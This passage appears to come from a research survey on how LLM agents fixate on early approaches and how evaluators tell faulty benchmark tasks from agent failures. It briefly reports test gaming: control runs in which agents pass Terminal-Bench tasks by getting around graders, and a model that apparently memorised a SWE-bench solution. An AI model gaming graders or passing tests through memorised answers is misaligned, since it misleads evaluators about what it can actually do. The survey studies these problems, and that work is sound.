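Tu and colleagues ran no experiment on authors, and the closest experiment tested a language model. *D3-Gym* had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write grading scripts for 50 tasks that already had human-written ones, then ran both sets on 424 solutions. When the model could see the instruction and previews of the data but not the reference solution's output, its scripts rejected every solution that the human-written scripts accepted. When it could also see the output, its scripts accepted 66% of them.

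Simple anchoring would make graders stricter once their writer had seen the expected result, but the opposite happened. Perhaps the model just needed to know what the output looked like before it could write a script to read it. This is weak evidence about people, but it shows a difficulty for any experiment on fixation, because seeing a solution can both narrow a writer's view and give them information they need.

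An experiment might give human data analysts the same dataset and research question, then divide them into three groups. The first group would write the instruction before solving the problem, and the second would solve the problem first. The third would write an instruction for a finished program that someone else wrote, roughly as ScienceAgentBench's annotators did. Every group would have the same total time with the data, so that haste couldn't explain a difference in results. Other analysts would then try to solve the problem from each instruction alone.

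Counting omissions would not be enough, because people who solve the problem first learn about choices that the others never face, so they might write fuller instructions and still be fixated. The researchers could instead ask all the writers to predict what share of their solvers will agree on the same answer. Suppose the writers who solved the problem first predict 80% on average and those who wrote the instruction first predict 60%, but only 50% of each group's solvers agree. Both groups are overconfident, but solving the problem first added 20 percentage points to the overestimate, which would be good evidence for the curse of knowledge. If both groups overestimated by the same amount, knowing the solution would not be the cause.

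Fixation needs to be measured separately. The writers could list every method they would accept, then judge a mix of valid and invalid answers from other analysts. If writers who had solved the problem listed fewer valid methods and rejected more valid answers than those who had not, that would support fixation. Some writers could also get an extra hour to revise their work. If the extra time eliminated most of the omissions, haste would be the better explanation.

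The third group is relevant to reviewers as well as authors. If reading someone else's program has much the same effect as writing one, showing ScienceAgentBench's experts the reference program may have made them worse at spotting what the instruction left out.

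## How agents settle too early on one approach

Researchers can test fixation more easily in agents than in task authors, because they can restart an agent from the same point and change only one thing. Several teams did this in 2026 and found that a bad start can keep an agent on the wrong approach, but the size of the effect varies greatly between models.

### Why an agent might fixate

A language model produces each new step by continuing the text so far, including its own earlier reasoning. Suppose an agent investigating a crash writes in its second step that the date format is the cause. That sentence becomes part of the input to every later step, and the agent soon bases plans and half-written repairs on it. *DeepRewind* (2026), which proposes a way of undoing such mistakes in research agents, describes early commitments as narrowing the hypotheses an agent considers, suppressing conflicting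 information and making recovery harder.

Early choices also affect what evidence the agent sees. An agent that suspects that the date format is wrong will search for date functions and open the files that contain them. It will probably find something suspicious there, and it may never open the file with the real fault.

A third cause is training. A model has seen some solutions far more often than others, so it is likely to try a familiar one first even when it doesn't fit the problem. This resembles Luchins's water jar experiment, except that the agent's practice took place during training, before it saw the task.

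An agent may also stay with one approach because of its instructions or software, rather than its own tendency to fixate.

### Useful and premature commitment

An agent has to settle on some approach to finish a task. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) therefore distinguishes premature commitment from ordinary commitment, which is just settling early and may do no harm.

The agent in the example has committed prematurely only if it stops investigating before testing the dates, or ignores a test that shows they are fine. Deciding early saves time if the date format is to blame, and loses a few steps if the agent is wrong but changes its mind after the test.

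Premature commitment is hard to observe because a run that follows one idea from start to finish looks much the same whether the idea was right or wrong. To identify it, researchers need to know what evidence should have led the agent to try another approach.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers put a file containing the solution into the agent's environment on tasks from the benchmarks Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and AppWorld. With every model tested, agents found the file more often than they used it. They were about as likely to use it when it was named README.md, which agents routinely open, as when its name identified it as the solution, so they probably didn't ignore it because the name made them think using it would be cheating. Attachment to an existing plan is a better explanation, though the agents may simply not have thought the file was relevant.

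### Giving agents a bad start

The most detailed experiment is by Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They generated 1,000 small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 very short documents about its people and events. Agents running on 10 models searched these documents to answer questions. Because the worlds were fictional, the models could not rely on memory, and the researchers knew which documents supported which answer. Xiao and Yu kept the question and documents the same and changed the agent's starting conditions in one of three ways.

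#### Putting the wrong document first

One question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results contains one document that supports the right answer, one that supports a wrong answer and one that supports neither. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of the two documents that support an answer.

Agents gave the wrong answer more often when the wrong document came first. The increase ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points across the nine models with a clear effect. When the models received all the evidence in full and did no searching, the order of the documents had no detectable effect on nine of the 10 models. This suggests that searching makes early evidence more influential, although the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models saw.

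The test was rather harsh because agents could make only three tool calls. An agent that searched once and opened both relevant documents had no calls left and had one document supporting each answer. Choosing the answer that came first is a poor way to break a tie, but it isn't quite fixation.

#### Starting from a dead end

Another question asks which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One trail of four documents leads to the answer, while a separate trail about the organizing committee does not. Xiao and Yu gave some agents a made-up history of 10 steps already spent on the wrong trail. They then checked whether each agent switched to the useful trail, which they defined as making at least one search that returned mostly documents from it.

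An agent might fail to switch just because a long history is distracting. To separate this from the effect of the dead end, Xiao and Yu gave other agents a history of the same shape and nearly the same length, made up of searches on irrelevant documents. The total loss of switching then splits into two parts:

(no history − neutral history) + (neutral history − dead-end history)

With Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, agents switched in 100% of runs with no history, 87% with the neutral history and 23.5% with the dead-end history. Context length therefore accounts for 13 points of the 76.5-point drop, and the dead-end content for the other 63.5. Two dead-end steps were enough to cause a large drop.

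Qwen3-Next was an extreme case. For the other eight models tested, the neutral history had no effect, and the dead-end content reduced switching by 0 to 17.4 points.

Xiao and Yu call this test "sunk cost", after people's reluctance to abandon something they have already invested in. But describing the earlier work as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference. The agents seem to have followed the existing line of investigation regardless of who had started it. The prompt also told them to "Continue your investigation from where you left off", so some of those that stayed on the dead-end line may have been following that instruction.

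#### Suggesting a wrong answer

In the last test, the user added a wrong guess to the question, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The guess lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable loss.

The table gives the effects in percentage points. It leaves out Claude Fable 5, which had too many missing responses for a reliable comparison and did not take the dead-end test.

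| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first | Switching lost to dead-end content | Accuracy lost to a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | None detected |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | None detected |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | None detected |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
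| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | None detected | 21.5 |

These models are hard to rank by how prone they are to fixation. The wrong guess had no effect on Opus 5, but dead-end work reduced its switching between approaches three times as much as it reduced Sol's. MiniMax M2.5 was the most sensitive to the order of results but the least sensitive to a dead end.

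The models also went wrong at different stages. Sol's problem was in searching. Its searches found evidence against the user's guess in 34.5% of runs, compared with 75.5% when the user offered no guess. With the guess, 68% of its queries included the suggested name, up from 15%. Because the search tool matched keywords, those queries tended to return documents about the wrong person. A better search engine might have reduced the damage. In the 66 runs where Sol opened a document with evidence against the guess, it never gave the suggested answer. MiniMax M2.5, however, opened such evidence in 135 runs and still gave the suggested answer in 45% of them.

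The guess came from the user, so some agents may have been deferring rather than fixating. Another condition came closer to testing whether agents get stuck on their own ideas, by having the agent state its own hypothesis before searching. No model with usable data lost a detectable amount of accuracy, and GLM-5 gained 9.5 points. This is evidence against the idea that agents simply cling to whatever they write first. However, the agents knew nothing about these fictional people, so their hypotheses may have been too vague to cling to.

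The newest models in the study are Opus 5, Fable 5 and the two versions of GPT-5.6, all older than GPT-6-Astra, which did so well on Chandra and colleagues' physics problems. The study's results differ so much, even among one company's models, that they are a poor guide to how newer models would do.

### Looking for commitment inside the model

Mehta and Datta tried to detect commitment from a model's internal activity before the run ended. They ran an agent 10 times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and recorded the model's hidden state at each step. This is a list of numbers, 8,192 of them in the main model, that represents what the model is processing. They then measured how similar the runs were at a given step:

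similarity = average of cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ) over all pairs of runs *i* and *j*

Here *h*ᵢ is the hidden state in run *i*. The cosine is 1 when two hidden states point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. If the average cosine across the 45 pairs from ten runs is high by the fourth step, the runs have reached much the same internal state, and Mehta and Datta treat this as a sign that the agent has settled on an approach.

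They compared this with how much run length varied, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean. By this measure, runs of 5 and 25 steps vary much more than runs of 12 and 13. Run length varied less on questions with more similar hidden states (*r* = −0.35). Similarity accounts for roughly 12% of the differences in variability between questions (*r*² ≈ 0.12).

A simpler measure, the similarity of the text that the runs had retrieved, did better. Its correlation with variability was −0.63, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added nothing significant. Runs that read the same documents may end up in similar states and behave in similar ways without having committed to a particular approach. This fits the idea that early searches shape the rest of a run, but it makes the hidden states less useful as a sign of fixation.

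The measure also can't distinguish commitment to a right answer from commitment to a wrong one. Similarity averaged 0.903 on 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right, and 0.932 on 21 that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same answer. The two groups overlapped, and the difference was not significant. On the harder questions, where premature commitment might matter most, similarity had almost no correlation with variability (*r* = −0.02).

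In a follow-up, Mehta and Datta inserted an instruction at the third step telling the agent to commit to a strategy. The instruction made run lengths 28% less variable than neutral text of the same length did, but it did not make the answers more accurate. The neutral text also raised the similarity of the hidden states without making the runs more consistent, so similarity can rise just because the runs share more words.

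The main model was Llama-3.1-70B, and the same negative correlation appeared in Qwen-2.5-72B and Phi-3-Medium. All three models date from 2024, which is old for agents in late 2026. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never saw an agent reject a correction. The paper measures whether agents settle on an approach but, despite its title, not whether they settle too soon.

### Familiar answers that override the evidence

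A medical benchmark gives the clearest evidence about habits from training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, wrote 5,383 pairs of patient stories covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap keeps most of the control's story but replaces the details that distinguish one disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. A model falls into the trap if it gets the control right and then gives the same diagnosis for the trap. The team's main measure is

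bias trap rate = traps given the control's diagnosis / controls diagnosed correctly

The rate was 43.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 51.9% for GPT-5 and 60.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Out of every 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 would get about 543 controls right. On the matching 543 traps, it would repeat the control's diagnosis about 282 times (51.9%), give the right diagnosis 158 times and give some other wrong diagnosis 103 times.

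GPT-5 completely ignored the details that should have changed the diagnosis in more than a third of its errors. Rates were high for diseases such as pulmonary embolism, whose symptoms overlap with those of more common conditions. The team argues that stronger models are more vulnerable because they have learned the usual patterns too well. This explanation is plausible for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the lower rates, and the team found no meaningful link between the rates and model size.

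Some of these failures might come from flaws in the benchmark. Three language models, including GPT-5 itself, checked the traps, and each pair needed approval from at least two of them. But the checkers knew the intended diagnosis and only had to decide whether the story supported it. Four physicians approved 96.1% of a sample of 1,500 pairs, but they also rated the given diagnoses rather than making their own. In both checks, knowing the intended diagnosis could have made it seem better supported than it was. The tested models also date from 2025, and most of them answered without searching or using tools, so the results are evidence about how models first approach a task and don't show what happens later in a run.

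Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) tried to copy Luchins's method more directly in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* and found very little. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the quick way is to ignore the sevens and add 5 and 9. Starting some runs with sums that had no shortcut did not change how many steps the models took, though with six problems per condition, only a large effect would have shown up. Haq and colleagues still see signs of a mental set because the models took three steps instead of one when prompted to reason step by step, but the prompt itself seems enough to explain that.

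### Choosing a helper too early

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a much simpler task, with no documents to search and no familiar answer to fall back on. An agent had to pass 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent didn't know this. Before each choice, it saw how often it had used each peer and how often each had been right. The prompt also included a note that a peer with few attempts might be underexplored.

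The team ran the experiment 30 times with each of three models, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs, the agent settled on one peer, sometimes the worse one, within the first few rounds and gave it nearly all the questions. GPT-5 explored more than the others but still much less than a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to the scores of options it has rarely tried.

There is a 20% chance (0.4 × 0.5) that A gets its first question wrong and B gets its first one right. A's record is then 0 out of 1, and B's is 1 out of 1. If the agent uses only B from then on, it will never discover its mistake, because A's record can't improve unless the agent tries A again.

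With these two peers, sending every question to B instead of A would mean about five fewer correct answers out of 50, a difference even a careful agent could find hard to detect. But Choi and colleagues also tested larger gaps. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen2.5-7B still often sent nearly every question to A. That is a small, old model, however, and the result may not generalize to stronger ones.

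### Fixation in failed coding runs

These researchers all designed tasks to provoke fixation. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead examined ordinary failures on SWE-bench Verified. The study covered three coding tools that all used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it randomly sampled 150 of the 329 problems that at least one tool had failed. Two of the tools were agents, and the third, Agentless, followed a fixed sequence of stages.

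Four annotators spent about 620 hours reading the records, with at least two people on each case. They found 342 failures, and a single attempt could have several. They sorted the failures into nine categories and 25 subcategories across three phases: finding the fault, writing the repair, and testing and revising it.

Several subcategories of failure look like fixation. In one SymPy task, the program crashed in radsimp.py, and the tool added a repair there without tracing the error back to its source. The fault was in sqrtdenest.py, which had passed on an empty list of values. In what Liu and colleagues call "non-progressive iteration", an agent repeatedly edits the same code with only trivial changes, such as a new variable name.

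Failures in the last phase became more common as tasks got harder. For OpenHands, one of the agents, they rose from 27% of failures on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. OpenHands finished 80% of its successful runs within 25 rounds, but took 54 rounds to finish 80% of its failed ones. Liu and colleagues attribute about 65% of all cases to flawed reasoning, including agents that stay with a failing plan. They attribute about 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment.

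The 65% includes failures other than fixation. Flawed reasoning also covers agents that make mistakes of logic, and the last phase includes agents that misread a test result or can't get the tests to run. Long runs are also weak evidence of fixation by themselves. An agent usually stops when it thinks it has a solution, so one that can't find any will run longer whether or not it keeps trying the same thing. Dong and colleagues' computer-use audit gives a narrower figure. It set benchmark errors aside first and found that planning loops made up 16.4% of the genuine failures.

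Liu and colleagues treated SWE-bench Verified as reliable, but OpenAI later found serious flaws in at least 82 of its 500 problems. These flaws matter most for the failures that Liu and colleagues blame on agents following bad advice in the issue. In one such case, the agent was clearly at fault because it adopted the reporter's proposed change, which fixed the reported example but broke others. But in tasks like the classifier task from *SWE-Proof*, the hidden tests depart from the issue's suggestion, so an annotator could easily mistake an agent that followed instructions for one that fixated on the suggestion.

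### A research agent that stayed near its last success

Coding tasks usually end within hours, but in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about 10 weeks as it tried to improve an image-recognition model. It ran roughly 100 experiments, one at a time. The agent kept and built on each change that improved the model's accuracy, and had to undo the others.

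The agent's first successful change produced about 80% of the total improvement on the first dataset. Progress then slowed, and in the later phases every idea extended the current best version. The agent never went back to an earlier design, even after long stretches with little progress.

The last few experiments show the pattern most clearly. The agent had just raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91% by adding a simplified attention block, a part that controls how the model combines information. Its next five ideas were small variations on that block, and all of them failed. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it was stuck. Once it wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation. When it did try something different, that failed too, and the researchers stopped the project.

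Safdar and Saadeldin mainly blame the workflow for this apparent fixation. A rule that keeps only immediate improvements forces any researcher to search near the current best version. Suppose that version scores 90%, and two changes each lower the score to 89% on their own but together would raise it to 93%. The agent would try each change separately and undo it, so it would never discover that the pair works.

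They also point out that the agent's behaviour changed when its permissions did. At first, only 2 of its 42 ideas involved changing the code rather than the settings. After the researchers gave it access to published papers and allowed code changes, 16 of its next 21 ideas did, with the same underlying model. This shows that the agent could work differently, though more code changes are to be expected once they are allowed.

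Safdar and Saadeldin attribute two of the agent's habits to the model itself rather than to the rule. After a bold idea failed, the agent went back to small changes for several turns, even when its instructions allowed another bold attempt. It also kept returning to a small set of well-known papers. But they studied one run of one agent and didn't compare it with a run under a different rule, so their view of which habits come from the model and which from the rule is an informed guess.

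### Switching approaches too often

Agents and the models behind them can also switch approaches too often. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) describes this as "underthinking" in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The models it studied tended to drop promising ideas early, and they switched more often in wrong answers than in right ones. In one example, a model went through 25 lines of thought in a single solution. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also links underthinking to wrong answers, and finds that it becomes more frequent as mathematics problems get harder. *SteadyThought* (2026) still describes reasoning models as switching too often, and criticizes existing remedies for discouraging all switching, even when it is useful.

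Frequent switching may be partly a symptom of difficulty. A model that struggles with a problem will try more ideas and is also more likely to get the answer wrong, so the switching didn't necessarily cause the error. The long loops in failed coding runs may also be partly a symptom of difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes switched approaches hastily. After a failed attempt, an agent would drop its approach for an unrelated one, leaving incompatible repairs in different parts of the code. They noticed this especially on the hardest tasks, where failures in the testing phase were also most common.

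Counting how often an agent changes its approach therefore can't show whether it is fixated. Xiao and Yu could treat switching as a good sign because they had built the dead end themselves. In an ordinary benchmark run, someone first has to work out whether the approach the agent abandoned or kept could have succeeded.

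## How to tell a faulty task from a stuck agent

An agent can fail a task ten times because the task is faulty or because it is too hard for the agent, so rerunning the agent after a failure may not be enough to tell which.

Suppose a task's author made three choices that the instruction doesn't mention. Each had two equally valid options, and the grader accepts only the author's combination. An agent does the analysis perfectly but has to guess each choice at random, so a single attempt passes with probability

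½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8

If the agent guesses afresh every time, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is

1 − (7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 73.7%

Another agent guesses at random on its first attempt and then repeats the same choices. It fails all ten attempts whenever it fails the first, which happens with probability 7/8.

| How the agent chooses | Passes one attempt | Passes at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
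| Guesses afresh each time | 12.5% | 73.7% |
| Repeats its first guesses | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Picks the author's option nine times in ten, afresh each time | 72.9% | Almost 100% |
| Has memorised the author's choices | 100% | 100% |

All four agents are equally good at the analysis. The first two have the same average score, but the one that repeats itself is much more likely to make the task look impossible. Agents fail because the author left something out, and an agent that fixates on one solution fails consistently.

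The last two agents score higher without being more capable. One happens to share the author's habits, and the other has memorized the solution, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with the edit_only parameter in SWE-bench Verified.

The exact percentages don't matter much, because real agents don't guess at random and valid options are rarely equally popular. But a pass rate of 0% or 100% isn't enough to judge a task by. Researchers have also looked at how different agents fail, whether the task's artifacts agree with each other, and what happens after someone repairs the task.

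### When every agent fails

In *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, Trashchenkov (2026) proposes that when every agent fails a task in the same way, evaluators should first suspect the task or its grader and inspect both. Under this rule, evaluators attribute the failures to the agents when the agents fail in different ways.

The benchmark covers 41 kinds of problem in electrical engineering. An agent submits a structured answer, and a program recalculates the physics to check it. Trashchenkov ran three agents, each with a model from a different company: Codex with GPT-5.5, Cursor's agent with Composer 2.5, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their shared failures exposed several faults in the tasks, including unstated conventions and comparisons that rejected acceptable answers. The agents recovered in each case once Trashchenkov corrected the task.

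The most serious error was in a grader. The task asked which section of a power line had failed, using indicators that register the surge of current flowing towards a fault. Suppose current flows from a substation past points A, B and C, and the fault lies between B and C. The indicators at A and B should register the surge, but the one at C should not, because the surge doesn't reach it. The grader used an off-by-one model in which the indicator at the far end of the faulty section also registers the surge. If only the indicators at A and B registered it, the grader would place the fault between A and B.

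All three agents named the same section, which fitted both the indicator readings and the pattern of customer complaints, but the grader accepted only a different one. The benchmark's checks had missed the error because Trashchenkov had derived the reference solver from the same function as the grader, so their answers matched. A task author who tests a reference solution against a grader built from it has the same problem, although the error here was an ordinary coding mistake and not a sign of fixation.

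A task may have no defect even if every agent fails it. All three agents also failed a task about scheduling energy storage, again in the same way, but Trashchenkov inspected it and concluded that the task was sound and the agents had a real weakness.

Shared weaknesses like this limit the rule. Agents that learned from similar textbooks and public code may make the same mistake, so three failures can be little more evidence than one. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty and three agents all fail them, and each agent also fails 5% of the sound tasks. If the failures on sound tasks are independent, all three agents fail only one sound task in 8,000, and 99.8% of unanimous failures come from faulty tasks. If the agents always fail the same sound tasks, that figure drops to 51%. Repeated runs of one agent are even weaker evidence, since Mehta and Datta's agent usually gave the same wrong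 answer each time to questions it couldn't answer.

Trashchenkov points out that the rule also gets weaker as tasks get harder. If each of the three agents independently fails half of the sound tasks, only about 30% of unanimous failures come from faulty tasks.

The rule can also miss a faulty task. In the example with three undocumented choices, three agents that guess independently will all fail about 67% of the time, but they will all choose the same wrong combination only about 1.4% of the time. Their answers will usually differ, so under the rule the failures would be attributed to the agents. Different answers are therefore worth reading too. If each one satisfies the instruction, the instruction probably allows too much.

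#### Checks that compare strong and weak models

Some benchmark builders instead check whether stronger models get higher scores. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from the company's own code changes. The system accepts a benchmark only if models known to be stronger pass clearly more tasks than weaker ones and every model's pass rate is between 10% and 85%.

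Three engineers then reviewed a sample of 30 tasks and 58 grading decisions, with one engineer per task. They judged five of the decisions wrong. All five were fails on tasks whose descriptions left out details of the original developer's change, such as the values in a fixed list of options. The grader, a language model comparing each agent's code with the developer's, had penalized agents for not including those details.

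As Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge, their checks can't catch an omission that lowers every model's score equally. The stronger model still comes out ahead, so a benchmark can rank agents correctly while understating what all of them can do.

#### Tasks that nobody has solved

On a very hard benchmark, tasks that every agent fails are common, and builders want some of them because they leave room for progress. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues, 2026) examines the production records of Terminal-Bench 3, which cover 639 scored tasks and 28,801 runs. Of those tasks, 125 had not been honestly passed by any agent.

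The records include three kinds of control run. One tests the author's reference solution to check that the grader accepts it. Another submits an empty solution, which the grader should reject. In the third, an agent tries to pass by any available means, including cheating. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues combined these with other records and assigned each task to the first category that fitted.

| What the records showed | Tasks |
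|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure problems caused at least half of the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by getting around the grader | 4 |
| Too little evidence that anyone could solve the task | 21 |
| The reference solution passed, with none of the problems above | 78 |

Two of the tasks had scores of 0% for different reasons. On pipeline-tied-weights, all 18 attempts ended in infrastructure failures before the agent had done any substantial work. On iron-codex, the reference solution worked, but agents failed 33 times after long efforts. The median failed attempt produced about 275,000 tokens (word fragments).

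The remaining 78 tasks are better candidates for real difficulty, but the evidence for many is thin. For 53, the records contain only one run of the reference solution. Like the author's own check, none of the controls tests the instruction. A task with three undocumented choices would therefore pass them all and, if agents kept guessing wrong, be counted among the 78. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues say that passing the screen doesn't prove that a task is intrinsically hard or that its grader accepts every valid solution.

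### Checking the artifacts against each other

An auditor can look for an undocumented choice directly by comparing the instruction with the reference solution and the grader. BenchGuard, the tool built by Tu and colleagues, does this by giving a language model all of a task's artifacts in a single prompt. The prompt takes the model through six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what the agent should produce.
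2. Trace the reference solution line by line and check its method, data and output.
3. Trace the grader and check whether it tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid format.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as wrong file paths.
6. Merge duplicate findings and write the report.

Two tests in the last phase keep the model from counting one defect twice or reporting two defects as one. Under the one-fix test, two findings count as one defect if a single repair would resolve both. In ScienceAgentBench's drug-ranking task, for example, a model might report both that the instruction wrongly asks for SMILES and that the grader wrongly looks for names. Changing the instruction to ask for names resolves both. Under the split test, concerns count as separate defects if someone could fix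 one while another remained. An instruction that omits both a filter and the choice of median over mean has two defects, because adding the filter would still leave that choice unspecified.

#### How many known defects the audit finds

The best test of this method uses the 24 issues from Phylo's expert revisions to BIXBench. The 12 confirmed defects in ScienceAgentBench are a weaker test because the audit itself found them.

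Tu and colleagues had five models audit the 50 BIXBench tasks. At least one model exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%), and the audit cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 (54.2%), so much of the success came from combining models that found different issues. When at least three models had to agree, the total fell to 11 (45.8%), fewer than Opus found alone. Every model entirely missed one issue, an ambiguous "frequency ratio".

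The 83.3% depends partly on what counts as a match. A language model decided whether each finding described the same problem as an expert's revision. When Tu and colleagues repeated this step with two other models, they got 19 and 17 exact matches, so the result could reasonably be as low as 71%. They also checked the original matches by hand and found no mistakes.

Using all five models means reading many findings, 383 for the 50 tasks. Of the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions, 200 had no demonstrated effect on scores: 112 general complaints about grading, 44 requests for information that agents already had, and 44 useful clarifications. Sorting all 272 took less than an hour. Someone investigating a failed run should therefore check a finding before concluding that the task is faulty.

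Models can also disagree sharply about what is faulty. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) used five models to look for flaws in the grading criteria of a medical benchmark. Their average agreement on which criteria were flawed was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the flaw, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed much more, at 0.74 to 0.88, when they used the criteria to grade answers. The share of criteria that a model said wrongly combined several requirements ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. An estimate from one auditing model may therefore depend as much on the model as on the benchmark.

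#### An auditor that can read the agent's run

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, from May 2026, describes Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA). ABA uses an agent that can open files and run commands, whereas BenchGuard's main method is a single model call. In static mode, ABA reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads records of agents attempting the task and the test output.

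ABA's instructions make almost exactly the distinction needed to diagnose a failed run. The auditor imagines giving five competent developers the instruction but not the tests. The task is at fault if the tests would reject most of their solutions, while the agent is at fault if it forgets a requirement that the instruction clearly states. A task that is clear but very hard counts as sound.

One Terminal-Bench 2 task fails this test. The agent must set up a virtual machine that can receive keystrokes from another program. The task's automated checks require a control socket, a connection point for such programs, at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock. The reference solution uses that path, but it isn't in the instruction. Many other arrangements would work, so five good developers would have no reason to choose that exact filename.

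The test's weakness is that the developers are imaginary. The auditor also reads the reference solution before judging how clear the instruction is, which might make the instruction seem clearer than it is, something like the curse of knowledge. LatchBio's experts had to solve problems from the prompt and data alone, which gave a more direct answer but at much greater cost.

When both tools used Claude Opus 4.6, ABA exactly identified 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard 13, and each found 10 of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects. A difference of two issues is too small to show which method is better. ABA costs more, at about $0.60 per task with a newer version of Opus, compared with about $0.12 for BenchGuard with Opus 4.6.

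A stronger test compared ABA's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers had made without seeing the audit. In trajectory mode, ABA exactly identified 14 of the 21 issues they had fixed. Human reviewers also checked 56 of the major problems that ABA reported in static mode across 12 benchmarks, fully confirming 73% and at least partly confirming 91%. They fully confirmed 92% of 25 major problems reported in trajectory mode, but those all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

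The two modes often produce different ratings. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the problems that trajectory mode rated as major. ABA's developers regard this as substantial overlap, but an audit of the files alone would have missed or downgraded nearly half of those problems.

Some of those extra problems could be mistakes, because an auditor that sees an agent fail may be more inclined to blame the task. The developers tested for this by checking whether the extra flags fell mainly on tasks the agent had failed. On most of the benchmarks they compared, trajectory mode flagged about as many passed tasks as static mode did, or more. This makes a simple bias against failed tasks less likely, but it doesn't show that the auditor assigns blame correctly in any particular run.

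Human review doesn't always settle whether a task is faulty. One task asked agents to collect links about AI models and to prefer official sources. For one model, the grader accepted only a link to a private user's copy of the code. ABA flagged this as a major fault, but the human reviewer disagreed. The published case doesn't give the reviewer's reason, and as described, the grader does seem to conflict with the task's instructions.

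### Repairing the task and running it again

An audit can find a fault in a task without showing that the fault caused a given failure, because the agent may have failed for another reason before the fault mattered. Repairing the task and rerunning the agent tests more directly whether the fault was responsible.

In the example with three undocumented choices, stating one of them in the instruction raises the chance of passing from 1/8 to 1/4. Stating all three raises it to 100%, even for the agent that repeats its first guesses, because nothing is left to guess. An agent would still fail if it lacked the skill for the analysis, or if it had settled on a plan and ignored the new instruction.

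ScienceAgentBench-Verified, the corrected edition of ScienceAgentBench, contains repairs of this kind, and *D3-Gym* compares scores on the two editions. In the table, "success" means that the output met the task's criterion, and "ran" means only that the program finished without errors and saved its output in the right place.

| Model and setup | Measure | Original | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, debugging its own code | Success | 35.3% | 38.2% |
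| Claude Sonnet 4.6, debugging its own code | Ran | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.2 | Ran | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Success, average of three runs | 6.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on a larger model's solutions | Success, average of three runs | 8.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on its own solutions | Ran, best of three | 58.8% | 54.9% |

Some scores rose and others fell, usually by the equivalent of one to four tasks out of 102. These changes were smaller than those produced by Zanoli and colleagues' repairs to their data-pipeline benchmark.

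Tu and colleagues interpret the rises as valid solutions that the original tasks had blocked, and the one fall they cite as the loss of credit that a model hadn't deserved. They may well be right about the rises, but their explanation of the fall is weaker. A version of Qwen3-8B dropped from 43.1% to 41.2% in its best-of-three rate for producing programs that run. That is a difference of two tasks, and the rate doesn't measure whether the answers are right.

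Chance could explain changes of this size in either direction. Suppose an agent has an even chance of passing each of ten tasks and always gets the same result on the other 92. If it runs the unchanged benchmark twice, the two scores will typically differ by about two tasks. On two coding benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues studied, up to one in six grading decisions changed between identical runs.

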